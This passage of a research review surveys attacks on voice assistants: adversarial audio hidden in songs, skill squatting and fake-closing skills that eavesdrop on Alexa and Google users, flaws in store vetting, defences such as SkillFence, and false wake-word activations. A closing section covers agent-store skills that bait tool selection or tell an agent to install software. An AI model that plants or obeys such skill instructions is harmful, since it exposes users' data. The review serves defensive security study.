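The altered files were also fragile. Random noise too faint to affect normal recognition broke the attack. Carlini and Wagner could make the files withstand faint noise or MP3 compression, but only by making the change about 10 or 15 decibels louder. The attack failed when the files were played through a loudspeaker. For this reason, Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, regard file-only attacks as a limited threat in the real world. That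 seems right for a smart speaker, since a stranger usually cannot feed it a file.

### Hiding the change under other sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in pitch and time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used this effect, called masking, to place changes where the original recording would cover them. The white-box attack used file input and targeted Kaldi, another open-source recogniser. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes these changes as imperceptible.

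Qin and colleagues also used masking in a white-box attack. They kept a 100% success rate with full sentences as targets, and a listener study confirmed that people effectively couldn't hear the changes. They then made changes that still worked under simulated distortions of a real environment. Chen and colleagues later cited this as a successful real-world attack, but Qin and colleagues claimed only to have made progress towards one.

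### Commands inside songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in music, which people already play near their devices. They had white-box access to Kaldi and put twelve commands into 26 songs, making more than 200 altered files. Kaldi recognised every command when it received the files directly.

Yuan and colleagues knew of no commercial device that ran Kaldi, so they built a substitute for the over-the-air test. A loudspeaker played the songs in a meeting room, an iPhone recorded them from 1.5 metres away, and Kaldi processed the recording. Success, which they defined as the share of words that Kaldi got right, ranged from 60% to 96% across two commands and three loudspeakers. The figures therefore do not show how often Kaldi recognised a whole command, and a real assistant might have rejected a command with one word missing.

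The changes had to be far stronger to work over the air. The added sound had between 1% and 4% of the song's power in the files, but about 70% in the over-the-air versions. Yuan and colleagues call this "slightly bigger", which is hard to reconcile with their measurements.

In the paper's online survey of 204 people, between 15% and 28% heard something abnormal in the file versions, depending on the type of music, compared with 65% for the over-the-air versions. None could make out the hidden words, even after several plays, and many blamed the noise on a bad loudspeaker or radio. The songs might still be good enough for an attacker, since people seldom investigate noise in music.

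### Commercial assistants

Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept the models in their assistants secret but also offered online transcription services. For a black-box attack on consumer assistants, Chen and colleagues used about 1,500 queries to such a service to build a rough imitation of its recogniser, then combined the imitation with Kaldi to make altered songs. They tested the songs over the air on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and an Amazon Echo, along with a stand-in device that used IBM's transcription service.

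The attack worked for 49 of 50 commands, or 98%, but the test was lenient. A command counted as a success if at least one altered song made the device carry it out twice in up to 30 plays. A song with an independent 10% chance of working on each play would pass that test about 82% of the time. Thirty-eight of the 50 commands worked in more than a third of plays, which is a more useful figure.

In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues tried eight commands ten times each, with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device. Their altered songs worked in 46 of 80 plays. Ordinary synthetic speech worked in all 80, and songs made with the earlier CommanderSong method never worked. Adversarial audio is therefore useful mainly when someone is in the room, because an attacker who expects nobody to be listening would do better with ordinary synthetic speech.

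The researchers also mixed songs with clear speech, adjusting the volume until the mixtures worked about as often as the altered songs. Of 70 listeners, 43% recognised at least half the command in these mixtures on first hearing. Nobody did so on first hearing the altered songs, and only 1.4% did on a second hearing. But only about one in six thought the altered songs sounded normal. Most heard noise, and 16% thought somebody was talking in the background.

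An attack's success on a company's online service was a poor guide to its success on the company's speaker. Amazon's transcription service recognised only four of ten hidden commands, but the Echo recognised all ten. The service also failed to recognise some clearly spoken commands, so Amazon may have used different models for the two products.

In January 2019, songs made to attack other assistants worked on Siri as well, but by July they had stopped working. Only one of eight mixtures of music and clear speech worked on Siri by then, so Chen and colleagues suspect that Apple had changed it to ignore speech with music behind it.

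### Crossing a room

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Delivery | Result | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Black-box | Over the air, about 3 m | 60% of commands understood | Loud noise; 41% of transcripts correct |
| Carlini and colleagues | White-box | Over the air, 0.5 m | 82 of 100 plays of one command | 1 of 377 transcripts correct |
| Carlini and Wagner | White-box | File | 100%; failed over the air | No study reported |
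| Qin and colleagues | White-box | File, plus simulated distortion | 100% as files | Effectively imperceptible as files |
| Yuan and colleagues | White-box | File | 100% of words | 15–28% heard something odd; none understood |
| Yuan and colleagues | White-box | Over the air, 1.5 m | 60–96% of words | 65% heard something odd; none understood |
| Chen and colleagues | Black-box | Over the air, 5 cm to 2 m | 49 of 50 commands worked at least twice in 30 plays | Over 80% heard noise or talking; none recognised half the command at first |

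Adversarial audio is most successful and hardest to notice when the file is fed directly to the recogniser rather than played through a loudspeaker. Echoes, background noise and imperfect loudspeakers blur the fine changes that these attacks depend on, but do little harm to ordinary speech. Louder changes survive better, but people are more likely to notice them.

The working distances were also short for a home. Abdullah and colleagues put the average American room at 11 by 16 feet, which makes the diagonal nearly 20 feet (about 6 metres). None of the over-the-air attacks in the table worked at that distance. Chen and colleagues reached 2 metres with one command on the Echo and 50 centimetres with a command on Cortana.

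Distance matters less if the victim's own television or radio plays the sound. Yuan and colleagues put a hidden "open the door" command in a YouTube video, and a phone app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK transcribed it from up to half a metre away. The app also transcribed the command from a radio tuned to a test broadcast. In both cases the app only displayed the text.

### Attacking an unknown model

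An attack transfers if a sound made to fool one model also fools another. Altered images often transfer between image classifiers, and many researchers expected altered audio to do the same.

Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer under conditions that should have made it easy. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 altered audio files and tried them on copies other than the one they were made for. None worked, and the attacker's text didn't appear even among the ten transcripts that the other copies ranked most likely.

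Using the same starting numbers for every copy made no difference. The researchers attribute this to small random variations that the graphics processors introduce during training, which give each copy slightly different boundaries between transcripts. They also made about 240,000 files with a second attack method, and none of these transferred either.

To see whether transfer was possible at all, they chose as the target the text that the recogniser already ranked second, which was almost correct. Of the lightly altered files, 6.5% transferred, compared with 40% of the more heavily altered ones. As with audio played over the air, an attacker can make the attack more reliable by making the change easier to hear.

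This evidence is somewhat weaker than the huge number of files makes it look, because all of them came from the same 98 recordings and attacked a single type of recogniser. But CommanderSong produced a similar result with different models. Its songs, made for Kaldi, never worked on DeepSpeech. Some did work on iFLYTEK's products, and Abdullah and colleagues suggest this may be because iFLYTEK had built its recogniser from a version of the same Kaldi model.

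An attacker who can query the target directly can adjust the sound according to its outputs, without relying on transfer from another model. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, reported 87% success with a black-box attack on a model that classifies short speech clips, and the added noise left 89% of listeners' judgements unchanged. Attacks on full sentences are much harder. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) lists two earlier attacks that each needed about 300,000 queries, and one of these attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time. Most commercial services charge for queries, and such a large number could alert the provider.

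### The dispute over practical importance

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that most of the attacks they surveyed couldn't be used against real systems, because the attacks failed in black-box conditions, over the air or on other models. *PhantomSound* (2023), which presents its own black-box attack, also notes that most earlier attacks had not worked on commercial devices and that nobody had verified their stealth.

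Devil's Whisper is the best evidence that adversarial audio can be designed to transfer between models. It is compatible with the transfer experiments by Abdullah and colleagues, who made each file to fool one model and then checked whether it also fooled another. Chen and colleagues designed their songs to transfer, which required both a model imitating the target and a second model. Without the imitation model, only one of four commands worked on Google Assistant and none worked on Google Home. With the imitation model alone, none of four worked on Google Home, even after more than three times as many queries.

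As sceptics argue, a sound made for one recogniser will rarely work on another by luck. But keeping the models secret did not make commercial assistants safe. In 2019 a team successfully attacked products from three large companies, though it had to work at close range, most listeners noticed something odd, and at least one assistant stopped responding to the sounds within months. A criminal would have to keep remaking the sounds as companies updated their models. Researchers have kept trying to reduce the effort required. The stated goal of *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), for instance, is a more efficient and stealthy black-box attack.

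The detailed results above date from 2016 to 2020, so they don't cover Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, or the audio-language models in newer voice agents. Those success rates may be too high or too low for current products. The argument about secrecy has become weaker because anyone can download Whisper. If a product runs an unmodified copy, an attacker can study the same model directly and doesn't need an attack that transfers from another one. Fine-tuning the model might help, but the iFLYTEK result is a reason not to count on it. The attacker would still have to get the sound across a room, which was difficult even for researchers with full access to Sphinx and Kaldi.

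## Studies of skill stores and confusable names

A skill squatter only has to publish a skill with a confusable name and wait for people to ask for the original. Unlike attacks that use ultrasound or altered audio, this doesn't require getting a sound to the victim's microphone, so the attacker can be anywhere, and one skill can reach every household that uses the store.

### How a spoken name selects a skill

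To open a skill, a user says the wake word, a phrase such as "open" or "ask", and the skill's invocation name, which is the spoken name its developer registered. Amazon's servers transcribe the request, look for a matching name and send the text, but not the recording, to the developer's server. That server returns a reply, which Alexa reads out.

Until April 2017, Alexa users had to enable a skill before they could use it, much as they would install a phone app. Amazon then let them open any skill just by saying its name. The change was convenient, but it removed the one step where a user might have looked at the developer's name and the reviews.

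Amazon also let developers reuse each other's skill names. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (not the DolphinAttack team) counted 66 Alexa skills called "cat facts" in late 2017, as reported in *Dangerous Skills* (2019). When a request matched several names, Alexa picked the longest, so "tell me funny cat facts" opened "funny cat facts" rather than "cat facts". Google banned duplicate names in its store but allowed similar ones.

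Skill squatting resembles typosquatting, in which someone registers a common misspelling of a web address to receive the visitors who mistype it. But skill squatting exploits the speech recogniser's mistakes, so a user can say the right name and still open the wrong skill.

If Alexa nearly always hears one word as another, an attacker can register the second word as a skill name. Random mistakes are of little use to an attacker, who can't know which name to register.

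### Separating consistent errors from random ones

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, looked for errors in Alexa's transcriptions of 11,460 recordings of single words. The recordings covered 188 words, spoken by 60 people from six dialect regions of the United States. Alexa sometimes transcribed the same recording differently, so the researchers submitted each one 50 times. Alexa got 68.9% of the words right. It probably did better in ordinary use, where the rest of a sentence helps to identify each word.

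For each word, the researchers calculated how often Alexa misheard it and what share of those errors produced the same wrong word. They called an error systematic if both figures were above 50%. Twenty-four of the 188 words met this test. Alexa always misheard "boil", for example, and heard it as "Boyle" 94.3% of the time. It also misheard "unadvised" every time, but in 147 different ways, so an attacker would have no obvious name to register.

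Eight of the 24 errors involved words that sound identical, such as "sail" and "sale". In ten more, the wrong word differed from the right one by a single speech sound, as when Alexa heard "wet" as "what". A better recogniser could fix these ten, but no recogniser can tell identical-sounding words apart without some other clue to what the user wants.

Kumar and colleagues tested the attack with 27 words that were consistently misheard in recordings of half of the speakers. For each word, they built two skills, one with the correct name and one with the misheard name, then asked for the correct one using recordings of the other half. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs.

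"At least once" is a generous standard when each pair had up to 150 tries. The success rates for individual pairs are more informative and average about 59%. Twelve of the wrong skills opened more than 80% of the time, and three of those opened every time. Seven opened between 3% and 27% of the time. "Boyle" never opened, despite the very consistent transcription error, and the researchers couldn't explain why. "Louder" failed because Alexa treated it as a command to turn up the volume.

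Some errors mainly affected one group of speakers. Eight of the 11 look-alike names aimed at a single dialect region, and ten of the 12 aimed at men or women, worked significantly better on the group they targeted. The regional rates are rough because each region had only ten speakers, but an attacker might be able to choose victims by accent.

For ethical reasons, the team ran all these tests in Amazon's developer environment, and assumed that Alexa would choose between published skills in the same way. In a follow-up article, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) showed what could happen after the wrong skill opened. They imitated the American Express skill and its login prompt, which appears on the customer's phone. A customer who signed in would have given the attacker their password.

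### Polite users and longer names

Zhang and colleagues found a second weakness that doesn't depend on mishearing. They surveyed 156 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, and more than 85% said they had opened skills with natural phrases instead of the bare command. When asked for their own examples, half of the Echo owners used "please" at least once. Because Alexa opened the skill with the longest matching name, a skill with "please" in its registered name could take requests meant for another skill.

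The researchers tried this with ten target skills on each platform. On Alexa, adding "please" to the name worked for all ten. Most of the added words failed on Google's assistant, apparently because Google filtered out suspicious names, but respelling the words got past the filter every time.

They also tested names that merely sounded alike by having 20 people read out 100 skill names for each platform. On average, Alexa consistently misheard 45 of a speaker's 100 names and Google misheard six. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018), used only five speakers and reported 31 for Alexa and six for Google. The Alexa figure evidently depends a good deal on the speaker.

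Most of these mishearings did no harm by themselves. If no skill had the misheard name, the assistant usually opened the nearest match, which was the right one. The danger arose when someone registered a skill under the misheard name. When the researchers registered such skills in test mode, with five targets per speaker, more than half of them opened on every attempt.

### Squatting on real customers

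Zhang and colleagues went further than Kumar's team by publishing skills in Amazon's store. Four had names similar to that of a popular sleep-sound skill. The fifth, a control, did the same job under an unrelated name. All five worked as advertised, and the researchers designed them not to collect private information.

Over three weeks, the four imitators attracted between 109 and 325 users each. These counts alone prove little, because the control attracted 200 users, more than two of the imitators did. Users' behaviour is better evidence. Users of the imitators left immediately an average of 0.33 to 0.73 times each, compared with 0.06 times for the control. They also made two to three times as many requests that the skill couldn't handle as the control's users did, and over a fifth of those requests were for sounds that only the popular skill offered.

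Some customers had clearly opened the wrong skill. The experiment couldn't measure how many, since others may have found the imitators in the store and chosen them. But it does show that squatting worked outside the laboratory, on people who didn't know they were part of a test. Many of them left quickly, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately written a different welcome message, whereas a criminal would have copied the original.

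### Pretending to close

In voice masquerading, an open skill appears to close or hand over to another skill but keeps running. When the user then says something meant for Alexa or another company, the attacker receives it as text.

The trick was possible because a running skill received nearly everything the user said, including most requests to stop. In the survey, 91% of Alexa users said they closed skills with "stop", which Alexa passed to the skill to act on. Only 14% used "exit", which made Alexa close the skill itself. Most people judged that a skill had closed when they heard "goodbye" or silence, both of which a malicious developer could produce, and 78% did not rely mainly on the speaker's light. In the researchers' tests, a skill that seemed to have closed could stay open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google's assistant, and for longer if people nearby kept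 talking.

The published sleep skills never did this to customers, but they recorded how often they could have. Of 9,582 requests, 485 were attempts to stop the skill and 52 were attempts to open a different one, together about one request in 18. Some users asked the sleep skills for the weather or told them to switch off the television, evidently believing they were talking to Alexa.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector with two parts. One checks a skill's replies for phrases that only the assistant should use, including reworded versions. The other estimates from the conversation whether the user is trying to address the assistant. The detector caught all 25 staged attacks, but the researchers had written these themselves, and they acknowledged that an attacker who knew the method might evade it. In the real conversations, it flagged 341 requests as attempts to leave the skill, and 326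 of them were. The researchers couldn't measure how many attempts it missed.

The team told Amazon and Google about the problems in February 2018, and Amazon began checking for silent replies. But in October 2019, both companies removed phishing and eavesdropping skills that another group of security researchers had published, according to *Alexa Google Assistant Phishing* (2019). Amazon said it had already put measures in place to prevent and detect such behaviour, and Google said it was adding more. Researchers later used a skill's access to the loudspeaker to make an Echo give commands to itself.

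### Counting suspicious names

To search a store for squatting, researchers need a measure of how alike two names sound. Zhang and colleagues wrote each name as a series of speech sounds and calculated the cheapest way to turn one series into the other. Replacing sound α with sound β costs

WC(α, β) = 1 − [SF(α, β) + SF(β, α)] / [F(α) + F(β)]

The figures come from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations in a dictionary. F is how often a sound occurs in them, and SF is how often one sound replaces another. If two sounds occur 1,000 times between them and replace each other 200 times, swapping them adds 0.8 to the distance between two names. Swapping two sounds that never replace each other adds 1. Two names with a total distance of zero are pronounced identically.

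Among 19,670 third-party Alexa skills, 4,718 (24%) had at least one rival whose name was within a phonetic distance of 1. Many of these had the same name as a rival. Excluding identical spellings left 531 skills (2.7%) with a rival that was pronounced the same. A few names looked suspicious, such as "me a dog fact", which makes sense only as the end of "tell me a dog fact".

Kumar and colleagues used their model of Alexa's errors to find 381 pairs of confusable names in the store. They considered eight worth a closer look, but had no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a name to deceive. In one case, a customer of Phish Geek, a skill about the band Phish, complained of hearing facts about fish, apparently after reaching another developer's skill, Fish Geek.

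They also estimated that 72.5% of all skill names could in theory be squatted. That figure is much weaker, because when the team tested the model on 12,869 new words, its predicted errors occurred for only 3,606.

The largest count is in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), for which Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries in January 2020. They compared names in the US store, the largest, using three standard methods of encoding pronunciation, and found 338 very similar pairs. They then removed the pairs that sounded different when spoken, which left 85. Some of these came from developers squatting on their own skills, registering a second spelling so that Alexa would find them more easily. Others were British and American spellings of the same word. The researchers found no systematic malicious squatting.

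| Study | Skills examined | Confusable names | Signs of deliberate abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | About 23,000 names, December 2017 | 381 pairs | Eight pairs worth a closer look; no clear evidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | 19,670 skills, November 2017 | 531 skills with an identical-sounding rival | A few suspicious names |
| Lentzsch and colleagues | 58,725 skills in the US store, January 2020 | 85 pairs | Nothing systematic |

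The three teams defined similarity differently, so the falling numbers don't show that squatting declined.

Lentzsch and colleagues also tested 36 pairs of similar names on an Echo, asking for both names in each pair. Alexa usually opened the skill with the standard spelling, such as "snake facts" rather than "snek facts". A squatter who merely misspells an ordinary word will therefore tend not to capture the original skill's users. Companies with invented or oddly spelled names are probably at more risk, because the recogniser tends to pick the ordinary word that sounds the same, as it did with Phish Geek.

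### Why tests and stores disagree

The tests and the store counts are compatible. Alexa would often open a confusable skill if one existed, but few people seemed to be publishing such skills for malicious purposes. Lentzsch and colleagues suggest that Amazon's countermeasures, perhaps prompted by the earlier research, may explain why they found so little.

Attackers may also have had little to steal, since many of the confusable skills offered facts about animals or soothing noises. A criminal would want to imitate a bank, but Amazon's reviewers are more likely to recognise a bank's name, and the criminal would still have to persuade the customer to hand over a password.

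A squatter has to publish the name where anyone can search for it, so a search that finds no squatters is stronger evidence that they are absent than a lack of complaints is for inaudible commands. But researchers can learn little about a skill's behaviour from its name. Each skill runs on its developer's server, where neither researchers nor Amazon can inspect the code. A skill with an innocent name could record what people say after it appears to close, and none of these counts would include it. The evidence is fairly good that squatting was not widespread in the US store in early 2020, but it can't rule out a handful of careful attackers.

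### What store vetting caught

Amazon reviews each skill before publication, a process it calls certification. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng and colleagues tested Amazon's and Google's reviews by submitting skills that deliberately broke the stores' rules on content and privacy. Over 15 months, Amazon certified all 234 skills it received from them, and Google certified 148 of 381 (39%). According to the project's web page, VPA Sec Lab's *Experiment Results*, Amazon's reviewers passed 193 skills the first time and rejected 41. They told the researchers which policy each rejected skill had broken, and passed all 41 on resubmission.

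These skills broke various rules but didn't necessarily use anyone else's name. Two other teams tested impersonation more directly. Lentzsch and colleagues opened developer accounts under the names of well-known companies and published skills as "Microsoft", "Samsung" and "Ring". A reviewer stopped them from using "Philips", which suggests the outcome depended on the reviewer.

For *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) submitted an Alexa skill whose name sounded just like that of the fitness company Fitbit. It passed Amazon's review after several attempts, although the researchers never published it. On one attempt, the reviewers, who were supposed to prevent this kind of confusion, asked for the skill and Alexa opened the real Fitbit skill instead, so they reported that the submitted skill didn't work.

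Even a perfect review would cover only what a skill does at the time of the review. Lentzsch and colleagues published a trip-planning skill, then changed the code on their own server so that the skill asked for the user's phone number. Amazon didn't review the change. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of the team worked, reported that Amazon had confirmed some of the problems and was working on countermeasures.

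Kumar and colleagues proposed that Amazon compare the pronunciation of each new name with those already in the store. This would take little effort and would stop the most obvious cases, but Hooda and colleagues point out two difficulties. Almost 9,000 skills already shared an invocation name with another, often for good reason, and Amazon would have to decide which to remove. A strict rule would also favor whoever registered a name first. On Google's platform, outsiders had already taken the names of popular services, which kept the real companies from using them.

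### Using the customer's history to choose

Hooda and colleagues built SkillFence, a defence that requires no changes to the store. It is a browser extension that checks the user's browsing history and Android apps to try to identify which skill the user wants. Someone who asks for Fitbit, for example, has probably visited the company's website or installed its app.

To find the genuine skill, SkillFence looks for a link from the company's own website to the skill's page on Amazon. An attacker can copy a store listing, but could add such a link only by breaking into the website. The extension then enables the genuine skill in the user's Alexa account and disables others that sound like it. In the researchers' tests, Alexa always chose an enabled skill over a disabled one.

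Hooda and colleagues evaluated the system with data from 116 users. It secured 90.83% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83%. In live tests of the secured skills, the number of times the wrong skill opened fell from 17 to zero.

A broader definition of "sounds like" lets SkillFence block more impostors but also disables more skills that the user might want later. At the setting the researchers preferred, the first set-up took about an hour, but later updates took less than a minute. SkillFence can't help if the user has never visited the company's website or if the website has no link to the skill. In those cases, Alexa chooses a skill as it would without SkillFence.

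An attacker might try to fool SkillFence by luring the user to a website that links to a malicious skill. SkillFence therefore ignores sites that the user hasn't visited repeatedly and explored. This makes the attack harder, but a stricter filter also excludes more of the sites that people really use.

SkillFence is more promising than name checks alone because it adds information beyond the sound of a name. But people must give a browser extension access to their history to be protected from an attack that few have encountered. Amazon could achieve much of the benefit more simply by requiring companies to link to their skills.

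### When a language model chooses the tool

Alexa customers in 2026 can still open a skill by saying its name, but Amazon can also pick a skill for a customer who doesn't name one. In that case, a squatter gains nothing from a name that sounds like another skill's, and instead tries to make the skill look like the best match for as many requests as possible.

A voice agent built on a language model typically chooses a tool by reading its written name and description, so it could transcribe every word correctly and still pick the wrong tool. Kumar and Zhang's success rates can't be applied to this choice because they measure how assistants heard and matched names, not how a model compares descriptions.

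At least one store for AI agents, ClawHub, has a *security audit* that checks skills for "trigger abuse", which includes overly broad triggers and "keyword baiting", meaning wording chosen to attract requests. These tactics resemble squatting, but the check doesn't show how often developers try them or how often they work on models.

The same audit shows that reviewers can inspect these skills more fully than those in the older stores. It flagged a skill that was presented as a certificate generator but also told the agent to install software and look through local records. The auditor could compare the skill's description with its instructions, which reviewers of Alexa skills couldn't do because the code ran on the developer's server. This comparison doesn't cover instructions that a skill downloads after its review, a risk the audit lists separately.

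## False activations and incidents in real use

Assistants also wake when nobody is attacking them. Researchers have measured how often this happens by playing recorded speech to smart speakers for days at a time and counting the false activations. These tests are repeatable, but they only roughly reproduce the conditions in a home. The best figures from ordinary use come from a lawsuit against Amazon and are far lower than the laboratory rates.

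### Television in a cabinet

For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to seven smart speakers in a cabinet insulated from outside noise. The twelve Netflix series they used contained just over a million words of dialogue. The shows had many different voices, and the subtitles showed what the actors were saying whenever a device woke.

The speakers were a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Microsoft's Cortana, and four Amazon Echo Dots from two generations. The researchers tested all four wake words that Echo owners could choose ("Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer"). A camera recorded the light each speaker shows when it wakes, and the researchers ignored any activation within 20 seconds of the real wake word. They ran the whole test twice in each city. In Boston, they later replayed the scenes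 that had woken a speaker, ten more times for most devices.

In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues released preliminary results from playing 125 hours of television to smart speakers. The speakers activated by mistake between 1.5 and 19 times per 24 hours of playback, depending on the device. Only 8.44% of the false activations occurred in at least three-quarters of the repeated playbacks, and the longest lasted 43 seconds. At least one newspaper headline used the figure of 19 a day.

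The team's final figures, produced after it improved its analysis, are lower. In the Boston tests, the Invoke woke most often, with 54 false activations over 134 hours, followed by a second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo", with 53. Both rates are about 0.40 an hour, or just under 10 a day, roughly half the preliminary maximum. Dubois and colleagues also treated the 43-second activations as outliers because they occurred in only one run. Most false activations were short. On the HomePod, half lasted at least 4 seconds and a tenth lasted at least 10, which is long enough to record a few sentences.

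The final paper's headline figure of 0.95 activations an hour is the rate for one Echo Dot during one series, *Riverdale*. It is based on about ten activations and is the highest rate among 132 combinations of device, wake word and series, so it is probably partly due to chance.

Even the 0.40 probably overestimates what an owner would experience. The researchers played the 134 hours twice but counted each scene only once, even if it woke the speaker both times. The rate per hour of listening would be 0.40 if every counted scene had woken the speaker in both plays, and 0.20 if every one had done so in only one play. Most scenes that woke a speaker did so in fewer than a quarter of all the runs, so the true figure is probably closer to 0.20.

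This inconsistency makes false activations hard for an owner to predict. A borderline sound can pass the detector's threshold once and fail the next time because of a little extra noise. But about 21% of the Google Home Mini's false activations and 18% of the HomePod's happened in more than three-quarters of the runs.

### The check in the cloud

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) tested eleven smart speakers from eight manufacturers, including three Chinese models and one German one. They put the speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each. The English test material ran for 13 days and included television series, news programmes, people reading aloud and recordings of real dinner parties. The researchers played everything twice and replayed each suspected false activation ten times to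 confirm it. Two people then checked that nobody had said the wake word.

Cortana had by far the most false activations, with 198. The four Echo Dots, identical except for their wake words, had 100 for "Alexa", 80 for "Computer", 67 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". Google's speaker had 23 and Apple's had 9.

These counts cover the small detector on the device. All the large manufacturers checked the wake word again on their servers. Schönherr and colleagues judged whether a false activation had passed this second check mainly from the device's light, which stayed on longer when the server accepted the wake word. About half of the false activations passed, depending on the wake word. The exception was Cortana, for which Microsoft's servers rejected all but eight of 197.

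For a voice agent, the second figure matters more, because a request that the server rejects cannot lead to an action. Cortana woke about 20 times as often as Siri in this test, but the two were probably much closer after the server check. The first figure still matters for privacy. The researchers gained full access to an older Echo, decrypted its traffic, and found that it had sent one or two seconds of sound before Amazon's server sent the command to stop.

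The researchers also found how Amazon tries to stop advertisements from waking its devices. The Echo stored about 50 acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of particular recordings, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products. Amazon replaced most of them every week and kept a larger collection on its servers. Live television can't be fingerprinted in advance, so Amazon uses a different method. If a presenter says "Alexa", Amazon's servers receive the same sound from many homes at once and send the devices a command to stop.

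This defence depends on many devices hearing the same thing, so it offers little protection against a sound played in a single home. It also matched some recordings to the fingerprint of an advertisement they didn't contain.

### Words that wake a speaker

Two other studies looked for the words responsible. For *LeakyPick* (2020), Mitev, Pazii and colleagues played single dictionary words to an Echo Dot and found 89 that woke it repeatedly. When they played each word ten times in the last round, 23 woke the device every time, while "Alexa" itself woke it nine times. Many of the 89 were rare technical terms, but some were everyday words such as "letter" and "mixer". More than half differed from "Alexa" by at least three steps on the researchers' measure of pronunciation.

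The study doesn't give a false activation rate for a home, since people don't speak in isolated dictionary words. The results also depended partly on the synthetic voice, because Mitev and colleagues could not reproduce some of the activations when a person said the words.

A later experiment suggests that this is a general problem with such lists. *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant* (Siegert, 2021) tested 89 words and short phrases that Schönherr and colleagues had found using synthetic speech, all of which had woken an Amazon speaker. (The matching number is a coincidence.) Volunteers recorded them at home, and Siegert played 5,251 usable recordings, from 76 people, to an Echo Dot. Only 150, or 2.87%, woke it.

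About three in ten people never woke the device, while others woke it with as many as eight phrases. Siegert found no clear link between these differences and age, sex, native language, speaking speed or recording quality. Recordings with more variation in pitch woke the device more often, so intonation seems to matter. This evidence is only suggestive, because people used their own equipment and most were not native English speakers.

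### Why the rates differ

Test material has a large effect on how often speakers activate by mistake. Before the television study, two members of the Northeastern team gave some early results to Consumer Reports for *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't*. They had set up four identical Echo speakers, one for each wake word. During 21 hours of audiobooks, the four speakers woke by mistake a total of 63 times, or about three times an hour. During nine episodes of *Gilmore Girls*, they woke by mistake ten times, which is about half the audiobook rate if an episode lasts about 45 minutes. The team later decided against using audiobooks, because written language differs from conversation and most books have a single narrator.

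Of the recordings used in these studies, the dinner parties in Schönherr and colleagues' tests come closest to real household conversation. In 24 hours of these recordings, "Alexa" had one false activation, compared with an average of six per 24 hours of television. Cortana also had one, compared with an average of 19. Google's speaker had seven in a day of dinner parties but three in five days of television. A day is a small sample, but the results show that testing with television can overstate false activations for one wake word and understate them for another. Dinner guests also spoke less than actors, which explains part of the difference.

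How people speak, and in which language, also affects false activations. *Narcos* caused the most false activations per word in the Northeastern and Imperial study, largely because of its Spanish dialogue, and mumbled or heavily accented English also triggered devices. When Schönherr and colleagues played the same episodes of *Modern Family* in English and in German, with the Echo set to the matching language, the wake word "Computer" had nine false activations in English and one in German. In the Northeastern and Imperial study, most devices had more false activations in Boston than in London, and very few scenes woke the same device in both cities. The researchers couldn't tell whether the software, the room or chance caused these differences.

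Some scenes that had reliably woken the Echo Dots in November 2019 rarely did so three months later. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon's system was adapting to the audio it received, but they couldn't confirm this from outside. An Echo's sensitivity can also change during the day. Schönherr and colleagues found that it accepted a weaker match to its wake word while playing music or handling a call.

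Lastly, the teams counted false activations differently. Dubois and colleagues included a speaker waking to "Alexandria", while Schönherr and colleagues excluded words related to the wake word and anything that failed to recur in ten replays. These differences may help explain the studies' largest disagreement, which was over the HomePod. Dubois's team counted 51 false activations in 134 hours and Schönherr's counted nine in 312 hours, a thirteenfold difference in the hourly rate. Apple's false activations were among the least repeatable in Schönherr's tests, so the replay rule would have removed a larger share of them, but differences in software and test material could also have contributed.

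Both teams detected activations mainly by watching the speakers' lights. Dubois and colleagues checked their camera recordings of the Amazon and Google devices against the companies' own logs, and the two agreed on more than 96% of false activations. The light was less reliable on Xiaomi's speaker, which seemed to upload some near misses without lighting up, so a count based on lights would leave those out.

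### From the laboratory to a living room

Television playback is good for comparing wake words because every device hears the same audio. It can also show which sounds cause false activations and whether an update has reduced them. It can't give the false activation rate for a household without more information, such as how long people talk each day, how far they sit from the smart speaker and how loud the television is. The tests also used new accounts and hundreds of voices, whereas a smart speaker at home mostly hears the same few people for years.

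Playback studies also deliberately exclude unwanted activations caused by someone on a programme saying the real wake word, because the device is then working as designed. In four days' worth of American news programmes, Schönherr and colleagues counted 62 uses of the word "Amazon", usually for the company and sometimes for the rainforest. The same programmes caused only 12 false activations for that wake word. A household that uses it and watches the news might therefore have more trouble with correct detections than with false ones. This varies by word and device, however. In the Northeastern and Imperial tests, characters said "computer" 60 times and the smart speakers responded only 12 times.

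### A rate from ordinary use

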